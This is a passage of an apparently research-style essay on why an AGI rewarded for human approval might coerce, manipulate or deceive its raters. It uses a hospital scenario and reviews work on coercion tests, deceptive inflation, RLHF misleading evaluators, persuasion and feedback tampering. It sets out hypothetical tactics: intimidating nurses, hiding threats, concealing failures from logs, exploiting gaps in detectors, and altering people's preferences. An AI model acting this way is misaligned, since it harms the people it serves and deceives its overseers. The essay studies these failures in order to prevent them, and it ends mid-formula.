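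In the simulation, researchers could also base the agent's reward on how often nurses obeyed it, how they rated it, or what they really thought of it, as recorded in a hidden variable. The break-even argument predicts that agents will intimidate nurses most when rewarded for obedience and least when rewarded for the hidden opinion, in which case they will manipulate nurses instead. The argument would be seriously weakened if agents that planned well, controlled everyone's pay and were rewarded for obedience still treated their critics like everyone else.

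## Rewarding only freely given approval

The obvious way to stop an AGI from frightening people into approving of it is to make approval given out of fear worthless to it. An old argument holds that such approval is worthless anyway. In Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), two minds each want the other to acknowledge them as independent, and they fight to the death over it. One gives in because it fears dying, and becomes the other's bondsman. The master is now acknowledged, but Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal". The master wanted an independent person to confirm his standing, but by winning he has made the only available person dependent on him.

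According to Cambridge University Press's blog, some scholars think Hegel's chapter isn't about social relations, and that the master and bondsman represent parts of a single mind. Even on the usual reading, the master is disappointed only because he wanted acknowledgement from an equal. An AGI that gets its reward from smiles doesn't want that, so it would have no reason to be disappointed.

Brennan and Pettit (2000) argue in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* that esteem is an involuntary response to how someone seems. People can't decide to think well of someone, so they can't sell their good opinion or give it away. Brennan and Pettit discuss trades and gifts rather than threats, but for the same reason, an AGI couldn't make people admire it by threatening them.

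However, Brennan and Pettit also describe three things that people can give at will and that tend to produce esteem: attention, praise in front of others, and association. An AGI could get all three by threats. It could make nurses read a weekly list of its successes, and some might sincerely come to think better of it. Cath, the frightened nurse who flatters it, could tell new recruits how wonderful it is, and they might believe her. A respected surgeon might agree out of fear to appear beside it at meetings. Brennan and Pettit note that openly bought praise convinces hardly anyone. Openly coerced praise would have the same problem, so an AGI would have a reason to hide its threats. Intimidation can therefore produce real esteem, much of it in people who were never afraid.

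Both arguments therefore offer protection only if the AGI's drive responds to whether approval was freely given. Even a reward for sincere esteem would count the admiration of the recruits Cath misled. To exclude coerced approval, the designers first have to say what makes approval free.

### Three tests of freedom

One test of whether approval was freely given is whether anybody made a threat. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, writes that most recent philosophers have followed Robert Nozick's 1969 account, which treats coercion roughly as using threats to put pressure on someone's will. Someone who makes a threat proposes to make you worse off than some baseline if you don't comply, while someone who makes an offer proposes to make you better off if you do. Nozick's baseline was what would have happened in the normal course of events.

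*Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Frankfurt's objection that this baseline is unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

The instability matters more when the AGI controls the normal course of events. Suppose nurses have always chosen ten days of their leave. The AGI cuts this to five for everyone, waits a year, and then lets nurses who praise it choose ten again. This is an offer if the baseline is the past year, but a threat if the baseline is the year before. The hospital could instead use a moral baseline, comparing the proposal with what nurses are entitled to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports Wertheimer's view that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue. Writing the ten days into a contract before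 the AGI arrived would prevent this trick, but would protect only what the contract mentioned.

The no-threat test also misses unstated threats. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* explains that coercion, on Nozick's account, always involves a proposal. Cath never received one, but she saw the AGI cut a critic's shifts and inferred the threat.

A better test for Cath is whether she could have withheld her approval without losing anything. Carroll and colleagues cite a similar definition, in which coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. They add that coercion, unlike manipulation, leaves the victim's ability to make decisions intact and relies on the victim sensibly choosing that option. A detector that looked for confused or irrational behaviour would therefore miss Cath's case, because flattering the AGI is sensible for her.

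Approval is forced only if the person would lose something by withholding it. Losing the AGI's services by leaving doesn't count. Ann, who sincerely admires the AGI, would lose an excellent rota if she moved to another hospital, but that doesn't make her admiration forced. Whether it is forced depends on how the AGI would treat her if she stayed and said she disliked it, which nobody can observe directly while she keeps praising it.

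Philip Pettit, who also wrote about esteem, is known for a stricter idea of freedom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit explains it with the Roman image of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The slave is still unfree because he has a master. American colonists made a similar complaint about British taxes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Britain might take only a penny from them, but the power to take that penny would also let it take their last one.

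The tests give different answers for four nurses.

- Ann admires the AGI, and managers can reverse any of its decisions.
- Ben has heard from the AGI that he will lose his leave unless he praises it, and nobody can overrule it.
- Cath has heard nothing, but she saw the AGI punish a critic and nobody could stop it.
- Finn also works under an AGI that nobody can overrule. It has never punished a critic and never would, and he sincerely admires it.

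| Nurse | No threat | No loss from withholding approval | No unchecked power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Free | Free | Free |
| Ben | Not free | Not free | Not free |
| Cath | Free | Not free | Not free |
| Finn | Free | Free | Not free |

Finn is the hard case because everyone would be in his position if an AGI became so powerful that no human institution could stop it. By Pettit's standard, nobody's approval of that AGI would ever be free. Pettit may well be right about freedom, but a reward based on his standard would always be zero, which is the same as having no approval drive.

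The designers could instead make the drive reward approval only while people are able to overrule the AGI. Even a patient agent would then have a reason to leave its off switch alone, since removing it would also end the reward. But an AGI that could remove the switch whenever it liked would already have unchecked power. If the rule covers only power the AGI has used, people's approval of this AGI still counts as freely given. If the rule also covers unused power, the AGI gets no reward.

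### Turning the tests into reward rules

A hospital could turn each test into a rule about which approval counts. Nobody has tried such rules on an agent with an approval drive, but it's easy to imagine how one could obey them and still intimidate people.

If ratings are anonymous, the AGI can't carry out a threat against a critic unless it works out who they are, for example from their writing style or the timing of their ratings. It could also threaten everyone at once, for example by saying it will cut a whole ward's leave whenever the ward's average rating falls. This works badly on a large ward. If one nurse among 50 gives a 1 instead of a 5, the average falls by only 0.08, so she can criticise the AGI without much risk to anyone. On a night shift of three, the same rating lowers the average by 1.33. An AGI that sets the rota could arrange for most ratings to come from small groups.

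Anonymity also makes honest service harder, because the AGI can't fix a nurse's problem if it doesn't know which nurse has it. And anonymity fits poorly with Byrnes's version of the drive, which responds to particular people.

The hospital could promise every nurse a transfer, at the same pay, to a ward where people write the rota, and reward the AGI only for approval from nurses who have this option. The AGI could then make the other ward so short-staffed that nobody wanted to go there, or hide the transfer form. Carroll and colleagues point out that a search engine can hold coercive power over people who rely on it, because it can hide some of their options. A separate budget for the other ward and a paper transfer form would help. The hospital would also have to keep counting the opinions of nurses who transferred, or the AGI could raise its average approval by driving out its critics.

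The AGI could get credit only where people can refuse its proposals and sometimes do. For example, nurses could vote on its proposals, any refusal would be final, and the AGI would get credit only if they rejected at least 5% of them. This would give nurses some actual power, as Pettit's test requires. But the AGI could add silly proposals for nurses to reject, such as painting the lifts purple, and still intimidate them into approving its staffing proposals. The rule would also punish an AGI whose proposals were so good that nurses had no reason to refuse.

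A better version would have managers secretly add some bad proposals of their own, and multiply the AGI's reward by

D = (share of good proposals approved) − (share of planted bad ones approved)

Nurses who felt free might approve 90% of the good proposals and 15% of the bad ones, which gives D = 0.75. Frightened nurses might approve 98% and 95%, which gives D = 0.03, because their approval barely depends on whether a proposal is good. An honest AGI would not be penalised for being good at its job. But an AGI that could recognise the planted proposals could let nurses reject those safely and punish them for rejecting its own. A more capable AGI would probably be better at recognising them.

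### How much coerced reward must a detector cancel?

Each of these rules would cancel some coerced reward and let the rest through. In the original break-even example, intimidation brought an average reward of 9, cost 1 in effort, and risked a loss of 50 with probability d. Suppose a detector cancels a share k of the coerced reward. Intimidation then nets

9(1 − k) − 1 − 50d = 8 − 9k − 50d

while earned respect still nets 3. So intimidation pays unless k is greater than (5 − 50d)/9.

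| Chance of retaliation (d) | Share the detector must cancel (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.56 |

This looks achievable. A detector that cancelled only 60% of coerced reward would make intimidation a bad choice even for an AGI that nobody could punish. If the detector turned each coerced reward of 10 into −10 instead of 0, the thresholds would halve, to 0.25 at d = 0.01 and 0.28 at d = 0.

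Cancelling honestly earned approval by mistake raises the thresholds. Some nurses are naturally effusive, and a detector might misclassify their thanks as fearful. If it cancelled 20% of honestly earned approval, earned respect would net only 1.6. At d = 0.01, the detector would then have to cancel 66% of coerced reward instead of 50%.

The more serious problem is that k will fall once an agent starts looking for gaps in the detector. Suppose there are ten ways to intimidate a nurse, and the detector cancels all the reward from nine of them and none from the tenth. Testers who tried methods at random would measure k as 0.9, but for an agent that used only the tenth method, k would be zero.

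An AGI could find the gap without losing much. At d = 0.01, an attempt that the detector catches nets −1.5, 4.5 less than earning respect, and an attempt that it misses nets 7.5, 4.5 more. So even if the AGI tried all nine wrong methods first, it would recover its losses after using the tenth nine times. An AGI that could model the detector might find the gap just by thinking.

Williams and colleagues' travel-booking chatbot found a gap of this kind when filtering stopped it from lying. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) raises the related worry that an AGI that wants some outcome, but also wants to follow society's norms, might get the outcome by gradually changing the norms. Byrnes compares this to the "Nearest Unblocked Strategy" problem.

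Designers could retrain the detector whenever they discovered a new method. This would raise k for known methods but leave the AGI with the methods designers were worst at discovering. Nobody has measured how quickly k would fall, so the thresholds are best read as minimum requirements under continual search.

### What behaviour can't reveal

A detector that left no gaps would have to know what each nurse really wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour in every possible situation is a policy π, so

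p(R) = π

An observer who knows exactly how a person behaves (π) still has to work out both what she wants (R) and how she pursues it (p), and for any R, some p produces the same π. Cath might praise the AGI because she wants to keep her shifts and acts sensibly, or because she wants to lose them and is hopeless at getting what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring simpler explanations of a person's behaviour doesn't help us work out what she wants. If one pair (p, R) explains the behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), which takes hardly any more information to describe. In this second pair, the person wants exactly the opposite and always pursues it as badly as possible. Some of the very simplest explanations are useless, such as that Cath wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does, or that she wants to do whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't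 prove, that any realistic account of a person is more complicated than these.

One of their examples is about flattery. Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob's confident betting suggests that his may be stronger. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and is relying on the odds being in her favour. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and is relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Looking at how she reached her decision might reveal which explanation is right, but only if you knew what the parts of her thinking stood for. The same would be true of a scan of Cath's brain.

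Detection may still be possible. People often agree about what someone else wants because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and how sensibly they act. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think designers will have to build some in. If the hospital assumes that its nurses are roughly sensible, it can rule out the stranger explanations of Cath's behaviour. Managers could then learn a lot from how she talks about the AGI when she has no reason to fear it. But an AGI with enough control could make sure that she always had a reason.

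### Preferences the agent has overridden

Armstrong and Mindermann also use their framework to describe an agent that overrides what a person wants, through anything from manipulative advertising to forced brain surgery. They measure this by regret, which is how much worse the person does, by her original preferences, than she would have if the agent had acted differently. If Ben assigns a value of 10 to a job where he can complain and 4 to one where threats keep him silent, threatening him causes a regret of 6. The measure also works for Dan, who is delighted with his altered brain, because it uses the preferences he had before the change.

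The definition has no natural baseline for non-interference. An agent that could help someone become perfectly rational but doesn't would also count as overriding that person's preferences, so leaving Ben alone with his bad habits could look like a milder version of threatening him. The two researchers concede that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas like self-determination.

An agent that is trying to serve people's preferences can also gain by overriding them. Suppose the AGI thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the adoring preferences it could give Dan would count as his real ones. They would be very easy to satisfy, and worth 1,000 if they counted. If they didn't count, Dan's altered life would still be worth 9.5 by his old preferences, compared with 10 if the AGI left him alone. Altering him is then worth

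0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 9.5 ≈ 10.5

on average, so the AGI would do it.

The designers could prevent this by capping how much any set of preferences can score. With a cap of 100, altering Dan would be worth only about 9.6. But if he isn't fully rational to begin with, the AGI can also gain by making him better at getting what he already wants, and the cap doesn't remove that gain. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human".

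### Protecting agency directly

All the rules so far have the same gap, because they cancel only the approval of the person the AGI coerced. When the AGI frightened Ben to stop him telling ten colleagues about its mistake, it lost 4 in approval and saved 10. It wasn't seeking Ben's approval, so refusing to count his approval wouldn't change its decision. His colleagues' approval would pass every test of being freely given, even though they wouldn't know about the mistake.

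The designers could instead penalise the AGI for taking away anyone's freedom, whatever the purpose. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew propose something like this in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They define agency as people's capacity to control their own future. They argue that people's intentions are partly products of their surroundings, so an AI system that only tries to satisfy those intentions will tend to change them or narrow people's options, even if it doesn't seek power. They would make preserving agency an objective separate from reward.

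They support this with simple simulations in which AI systems recommend actions to people. The simulated systems are truthful and don't coerce anyone, but small random biases can still grow and reduce people's agency. Systems that can also affect values can change those values drastically, even if their influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations show that this process is possible in a toy world, but not how strong the effect would be among real nurses.

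At the hospital, a penalty for silencing Ben would have to exceed 6. With thirty colleagues to keep happy instead of ten, it would have to exceed 26, so any fixed penalty would fail with a large enough audience. An absolute limit would be safer, and the three researchers suggest hard-coding limits on how far AI systems can influence people's values.

Someone would still have to measure the loss of agency. The three researchers argue that because people can feel in control when they aren't, AI systems must do more and more of the measuring. They list as a limitation the enormous amount of computation needed to do this for everyone. A hospital that followed their advice would have a machine judging whether Ben was still free, and if that machine were the AGI itself, it would have an obvious interest in finding that he was.

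Byrnes doubts that agency has a definition robust enough for an AGI to use. He thinks people see an action as yours when they can trace it to your free will, which they imagine has no earlier cause. If they trace it to someone else's will instead, they say that person manipulated you. But everyone's wants have earlier causes, including hormones and upbringing. The better an AGI could predict people, the more it would see their choices as results of their circumstances, and the less sense it would make to ask whether it had left them free to choose.

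He adds that people who become good at influencing others usually call it inspiration or leadership rather than manipulation. He expects that an AGI that wants not to manipulate anyone could excuse its own behavior in the same way.

He also reviews other people's proposals and finds that none solves his problem. Max Harms suggested, as a stopgap, comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This would penalise the AI for good advice as well as for brainwashing, since even true information can change what people want. Abram Demski defines an agent as something whose results you can predict better than its methods. Someone brainwashed by an AGI into wanting paperclips would still count as an agent if they pursued them cleverly.

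One commenter replied that a workable notion of non-manipulation probably exists, because a general intelligence has to split problems into parts and would achieve very little if the process working on one part kept overwriting the goals of the others. Byrnes answered that people manage this by keeping their larger goal at the back of their minds. An AGI could similarly keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop any plan that would upset the supervisor. He considers this the obvious approach but doesn't know how to build it reliably.

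His argument applies less strongly to threats than to manipulation. To establish that the AGI coerced Ben, we need to know what would happen to him if he complained, not whether his wants have causes. A contract or a separately funded ward can change what would happen, however well the AGI predicts him. Designers therefore have a better chance of defining coercion than manipulation. But an AGI that could reliably change what nurses wanted could leave the ratings anonymous and the transfers open, because no nurse would want to criticise it or leave.

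## Rewarding only informed approval

A nurse can be free to criticise the hospital's AGI and still approve of it for bad reasons. Suppose Gita rates it anonymously, could transfer to another ward tomorrow, and has managers who can overrule any of its decisions. The AGI tells her that it argued with those managers for a week to get her Christmas leave, but they had granted the leave before it asked. Gita's approval is free, but it is based on a false claim. To avoid rewarding such approval, the designers would have to reward only informed approval, which comes from someone who knows what the AGI did, how it did it and what the results were.

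### Four marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI systems with four marks.

- Incentive: the system gets more reward in training if it changes what a person does, believes or wants.
- Intent: the system reasons or plans about how influencing the person will serve its objective, so the influence isn't an accident.
- Harm: on one definition they cite, the person would have been better off overall if the system hadn't acted.
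- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.

If the AGI planned its lie to Gita, the lie has at least three of these marks. Harm is less clear, because she would have had the same leave anyway. People are also most likely to disagree about harm. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to change it, and whether that harms anyone depends on how much you value their deliberation.

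Requiring approval to be informed mainly addresses covertness. It also weakens the AGI's incentive to lie, since Gita would presumably stop being grateful if she learned about the lie, but it gives the AGI a new incentive to control what she learns. The requirement does nothing about intent, and it addresses harm only if she finds out how things turned out.

True statements can manipulate people too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about recent crashes to keep you from boarding a plane. The AGI could truthfully tell Gita that complaints about the rota had halved, without mentioning that it had made the complaints form four pages longer. So she would need to know whether its statements were true and what it had left out.

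The designers could define informed approval in at least three ways.

| Version | Who judges | What the judge knows |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The nurse, soon after the AGI acts | What the AGI did and how |
| Hindsight | The nurse, later on | How things turned out as well |
| Idealised approval | An imagined, better-informed nurse, whose verdict a model estimates | Everything relevant |

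### When disclosure is incomplete

No nurse could read a record of everything the AGI did, so full disclosure would really be partial disclosure. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training on human feedback does in that case. Their evaluator sees only some signs, o, of what happened, s. She forms a belief about what might have happened and judges the agent by its average value under that belief:

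apparent value of s = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to s′ having happened, G(s′) is the true value of s′, and the sum is over every possible s′. Standard training then maximises apparent value instead of true value.

They proved a result for cases where what happened fully determines what she sees. Suppose one agent looks as good as possible to her but isn't the best, and another is the best but looks worse. Compared with the second, the first must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. Deceptive inflation means looking better by making her overestimate its work more. Overjustification means giving up real value to stop her underestimating its work.

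One of their examples is an assistant that hides error messages while installing software. In a hospital version, with invented numbers, an AGI might try to fill a vacant shift and decide beforehand whether a failure would appear in the ward manager's log. A success looks the same either way. The manager scores a visible failure at −5, no attempt at 0 and a concealed failure at −6. If the log is empty and she thinks there is a probability p that the AGI concealed a failure, she gives it −6p. The AGI therefore scores better by concealing a failure than by showing it whenever p is below 5/6, or about 83%.

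More suspicion is only a partial remedy because it encourages overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student spending the whole weekly hour with an adviser going over last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. An AGI with a suspicious manager might likewise document shifts when it should be filling them.

The designers could instead correct for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this on four toy cases in which standard training had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method requires a good model of what the evaluator believes, and even a perfect model sometimes leaves it unclear what she wants, however many judgements she gives. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of such models further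 and proposes a way to use them in practice.

The analysis also leaves out agents that tell the evaluator directly how things went. An AGI that wrote its own progress reports would have even more ways to raise its apparent value.

### Whether training misleads real judges

The best-known experiment on this question is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training models on human ratings, makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students experienced in programming to judge the programs, with ten minutes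 for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators accepted many more of their mistakes.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
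| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained question-answering model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

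Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs may explain much of this. In the question-answering task, the reward model never saw the passage in question, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. The model in training usually couldn't have got the answer right either, because the setup had cut 86–88% of the passages too short to contain it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed the problems only in the version with general chatbot ratings, and there they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

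The criticism seems serious, and the study is now weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It is still relevant to an approval drive because, through the bug, it accidentally tested an uninformed approver. A judge that couldn't see the passage rewarded persuasive arguments, and people who could see it but had only three minutes then found the resulting arguments convincing. A nurse reading the AGI's report at the end of a long shift would be in roughly the same position as those people.

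### Waiting for the results

The designers could wait to ask for approval until the nurse knows how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. They trained some chatbots on ratings given straight after the conversation, and others on ratings given after the user had seen the outcome. A larger language model played the users and simulated the outcomes. The chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution.

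They then ran a study with 200 people, who each had to shop for an item with a particular feature. Participants questioned one of the two kinds of chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Those who bought something then learned whether it had the feature, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to return the item.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
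|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the buyer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The actual benefit was −1 for an item without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable item at the lowest price. People liked the two chatbots about equally before they learned the outcome, so asking them then would not have revealed which one was misleading them.

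Hindsight helps here because the chatbot can raise a customer's hopes about a television but can't change the television. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation of the outcome works, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. A hospital's AGI could violate that condition because it controls many outcomes. Suppose a ward rejects the AGI's rota and writes its own. If the AGI then sends that ward its least experienced temporary staff, the nurses will see their own rota fail and may sincerely conclude that they should have listened to the AGI.

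Hindsight also doesn't show people what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In the study, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If the AGI talked Gita out of applying for a promotion, she would never find out how she would have done in the job.

The AGI's actions may also change the person who later judges them. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking users afterwards whether they approve of a change in themselves, and note that philosophers dispute whether we can compare a person's earlier and later selves in this way. Dan, whose brain the AGI altered so that he would adore it, would approve wholeheartedly. Deciding how long to wait before asking is a separate problem, since a longer wait gives the AGI more time to influence the answer.

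### What a better-informed person would say

The AGI could instead be rewarded for the approval that Gita would give if she knew everything relevant and reasoned well. According to Kenton and colleagues, the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed informed preferences among the things an AI system might aim to satisfy, though he thought society's values might be a better target.

Lang and colleagues provide some theoretical support. If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaved in every situation and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, the agent's apparent value would equal its true value, even if she never watched it. They rightly call this case unrealistic, but it shows that an agent would have nothing to gain by trying to deceive such an evaluator.

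Nobody can consult the ideal judge, so a model has to estimate her verdict. To do that, it has to separate Gita's mistaken opinions, which more information would correct, from those that express what she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies here, because Gita's behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Idealised approval could also let the AGI justify ignoring people. Suppose Eve, who openly dislikes the AGI, objects to it reading staff messages. The AGI predicts that a better-informed Eve would approve, because the messages helped it prevent two medication errors. The prediction might be right, but Eve's actual objection would no longer reduce the AGI's reward, and she would have no way to show that the prediction was wrong.

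One possible safeguard is to use the lower of the two scores:

reward = min(actual approval, estimated informed approval)

Suppose Gita's actual approval is +0.8, but the model estimates that it would be −0.5 if she knew about the lie. The AGI then gets −0.5. If Eve's actual approval is −0.8 and her estimated informed approval is +0.6, the AGI gets −0.8. So it can't gain reward by fooling Gita or overruling Eve. The rule would discourage useful but unpopular decisions, and nobody has tested it. It also still depends on the model being good enough to detect what Gita has missed.

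### Who informs the approver?

Real approvers need someone to inform them, and whoever does so can also persuade them. If the AGI informs Gita, it will probably be very good at persuading her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in experiments on 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

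The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the policies, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

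The AI models were probably more persuasive because they made more checkable claims, which is a problem for full disclosure. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. An AGI that told Gita everything would make a great many claims, and their number might well persuade her whether or not they were true.

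These were conversations about public policy between strangers, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade. Gita knows her own ward, but the AI models still had an advantage, though a somewhat smaller one, with people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less).

The study suggests some partial remedies. An AI made to write at human length and speed was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it, so a hospital could limit the length of the AGI's reports, though the AGI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. A delay would help if the AGI spoke to Gita only once, but it speaks to her every day. Telling her that an AI wrote the report probably wouldn't help, since Hackenburg and colleagues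 cite research in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

The hospital could use a second AI system to check the AGI's claims. But if the second system also earned its reward from Gita's approval, it would have a reason to tell her what she wanted to hear, and the hospital would need a third system to check it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a version called debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge who picks the winner. Debate relies on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. They warn that a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth, but still think systems that can debate are probably better than systems that can't.

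Teaching approvers how persuasion works may also help. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested giving this knowledge to both sides. The knowledge made AI-generated false claims more believable, but fully briefing the evaluators more than offset this. The evaluators were AI personas, though, so the result is more relevant to a model standing in for the nurses than to the nurses themselves.

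The regress stops wherever the approver can check something without relying on anybody's account of it. Gita could look at the date on the managers' letter and see that they approved her leave before the AGI asked. Nurses can count the colleagues on the ward at night. But they can't directly check why the AGI chose one rota over a thousand others, and as the AGI takes on more complicated work, they will be able to check a smaller share of it.

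### The fully informed hostage

Even if all of this worked and every approver knew everything relevant, coercion would still get the AGI rewarded. Suppose a gunman holds a man hostage and tells him to praise the gunman on camera. The hostage agrees, knowing that the gun is loaded, that the gunman has shot someone for refusing, and exactly what the recording is for.

All three versions of informed approval would count the hostage's yes. He already has full disclosure. If he later learns that another hostage refused and died, hindsight will make him more certain that he was right to comply. A perfectly informed and rational version of him would also say yes. The designers could ask what he would say if there were no gun, but that would test whether his approval was free, not whether it was informed.

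Under Carroll and colleagues' distinction, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Revealing a manipulative influence can therefore turn it into coercion as easily as into honest persuasion. It may even strengthen a threat. If the hospital published a complete and accurate record of every critic whose leave the AGI had cut, Ben would be better informed but also more frightened.

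So freedom and information are separate requirements, and an approval drive needs both. A reward that checked only for freedom would count the approval of Gita, who is misinformed. One that checked only for information would count the approval of Ben, who knows exactly what will happen to him if he complains but isn't free. Each requirement also depends on the other in practice. A right to transfer is useless to a nurse who has never heard of it, and much of what nurses know about the AGI comes from colleagues, who will keep quiet about its mistakes if they are afraid.

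## Separating approval from the agent's influence over the approver

Any test of whether a nurse's approval is free or informed needs a detector, and an agent rewarded for fooling the detector will look for gaps in it. The designers could instead try to train the AGI so that it gets no reward for influencing the people who rate it. They would then not need to tell a frightened smile from a sincere one. Ben might still be afraid of the AGI, but his fear would never have raised its reward, so training would not have taught it to frighten him.

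### Drawing the routes to reward

Feedback tampering is when an agent raises its reward by influencing the person who supplies it, instead of doing what that person wanted. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward.

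At the hospital, two of the chains would be

rota → conditions on the ward → nurse's rating → reward

rota → nurse's fear → nurse's rating → reward

The designers want the AGI to earn its reward by improving conditions on the ward, and earning it through the nurse's fear is feedback tampering. If they could remove any one arrow from the chain that includes her fear, the AGI would have no reason to frighten her. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes the underlying test, which is whether it would matter to an agent if it could choose its influence on one thing separately from its influence on everything else. With the arrow removed, it wouldn't matter to the AGI how afraid the nurse was.

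The AGI could still frighten her by accident, for example by cancelling leave without explanation. And although a missing chain in the diagrams shows that the agent has no reason to tamper, a chain that is present shows only that it might have one.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward settings itself, and an ordinary reward-maximiser sets them to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

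One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by editing the function. However, an agent that is collecting rocks will avoid the user if it expects a correction to make it stop. An agent that plans as though no correction were coming has no reason to avoid the user, and in the example it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

Another remedy is to use the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The hospital could score the AGI by the standards Ben would have held if it had reprinted last year's rota. Frightening Ben would not change those standards. But the AGI would still have a reason to find out what they are, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent of this kind might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences. So an agent with no reason to coerce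 approval could still have a reason to coerce people into giving it information.

### Rating an act the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a way to break the link between a threat and the rating it produces. At each step of training:

1. The agent picks an act at random, according to its current tendencies, and carries it out.
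2. It picks another act independently, according to the same tendencies, and asks the approver about it.
3. The approver rates the act in the question.
4. The learning algorithm makes that act more or less likely, depending on the rating. It learns nothing about the act that the agent carried out.

The rating should already take long-term consequences into account, so the algorithm maximises each rating by itself and ignores later ones.

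Suppose the AGI threatens a nurse and then asks her what she would think of an extra break in the afternoon. She gives a high rating because she is frightened, but the rating applies to the break. Threats are rated only when the AGI asks about them, and it will usually ask when it hasn't just made one.

This works under an assumption that Uesato and colleagues state precisely. The rating that the algorithm receives is

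observed rating = true rating of the act in the question + c

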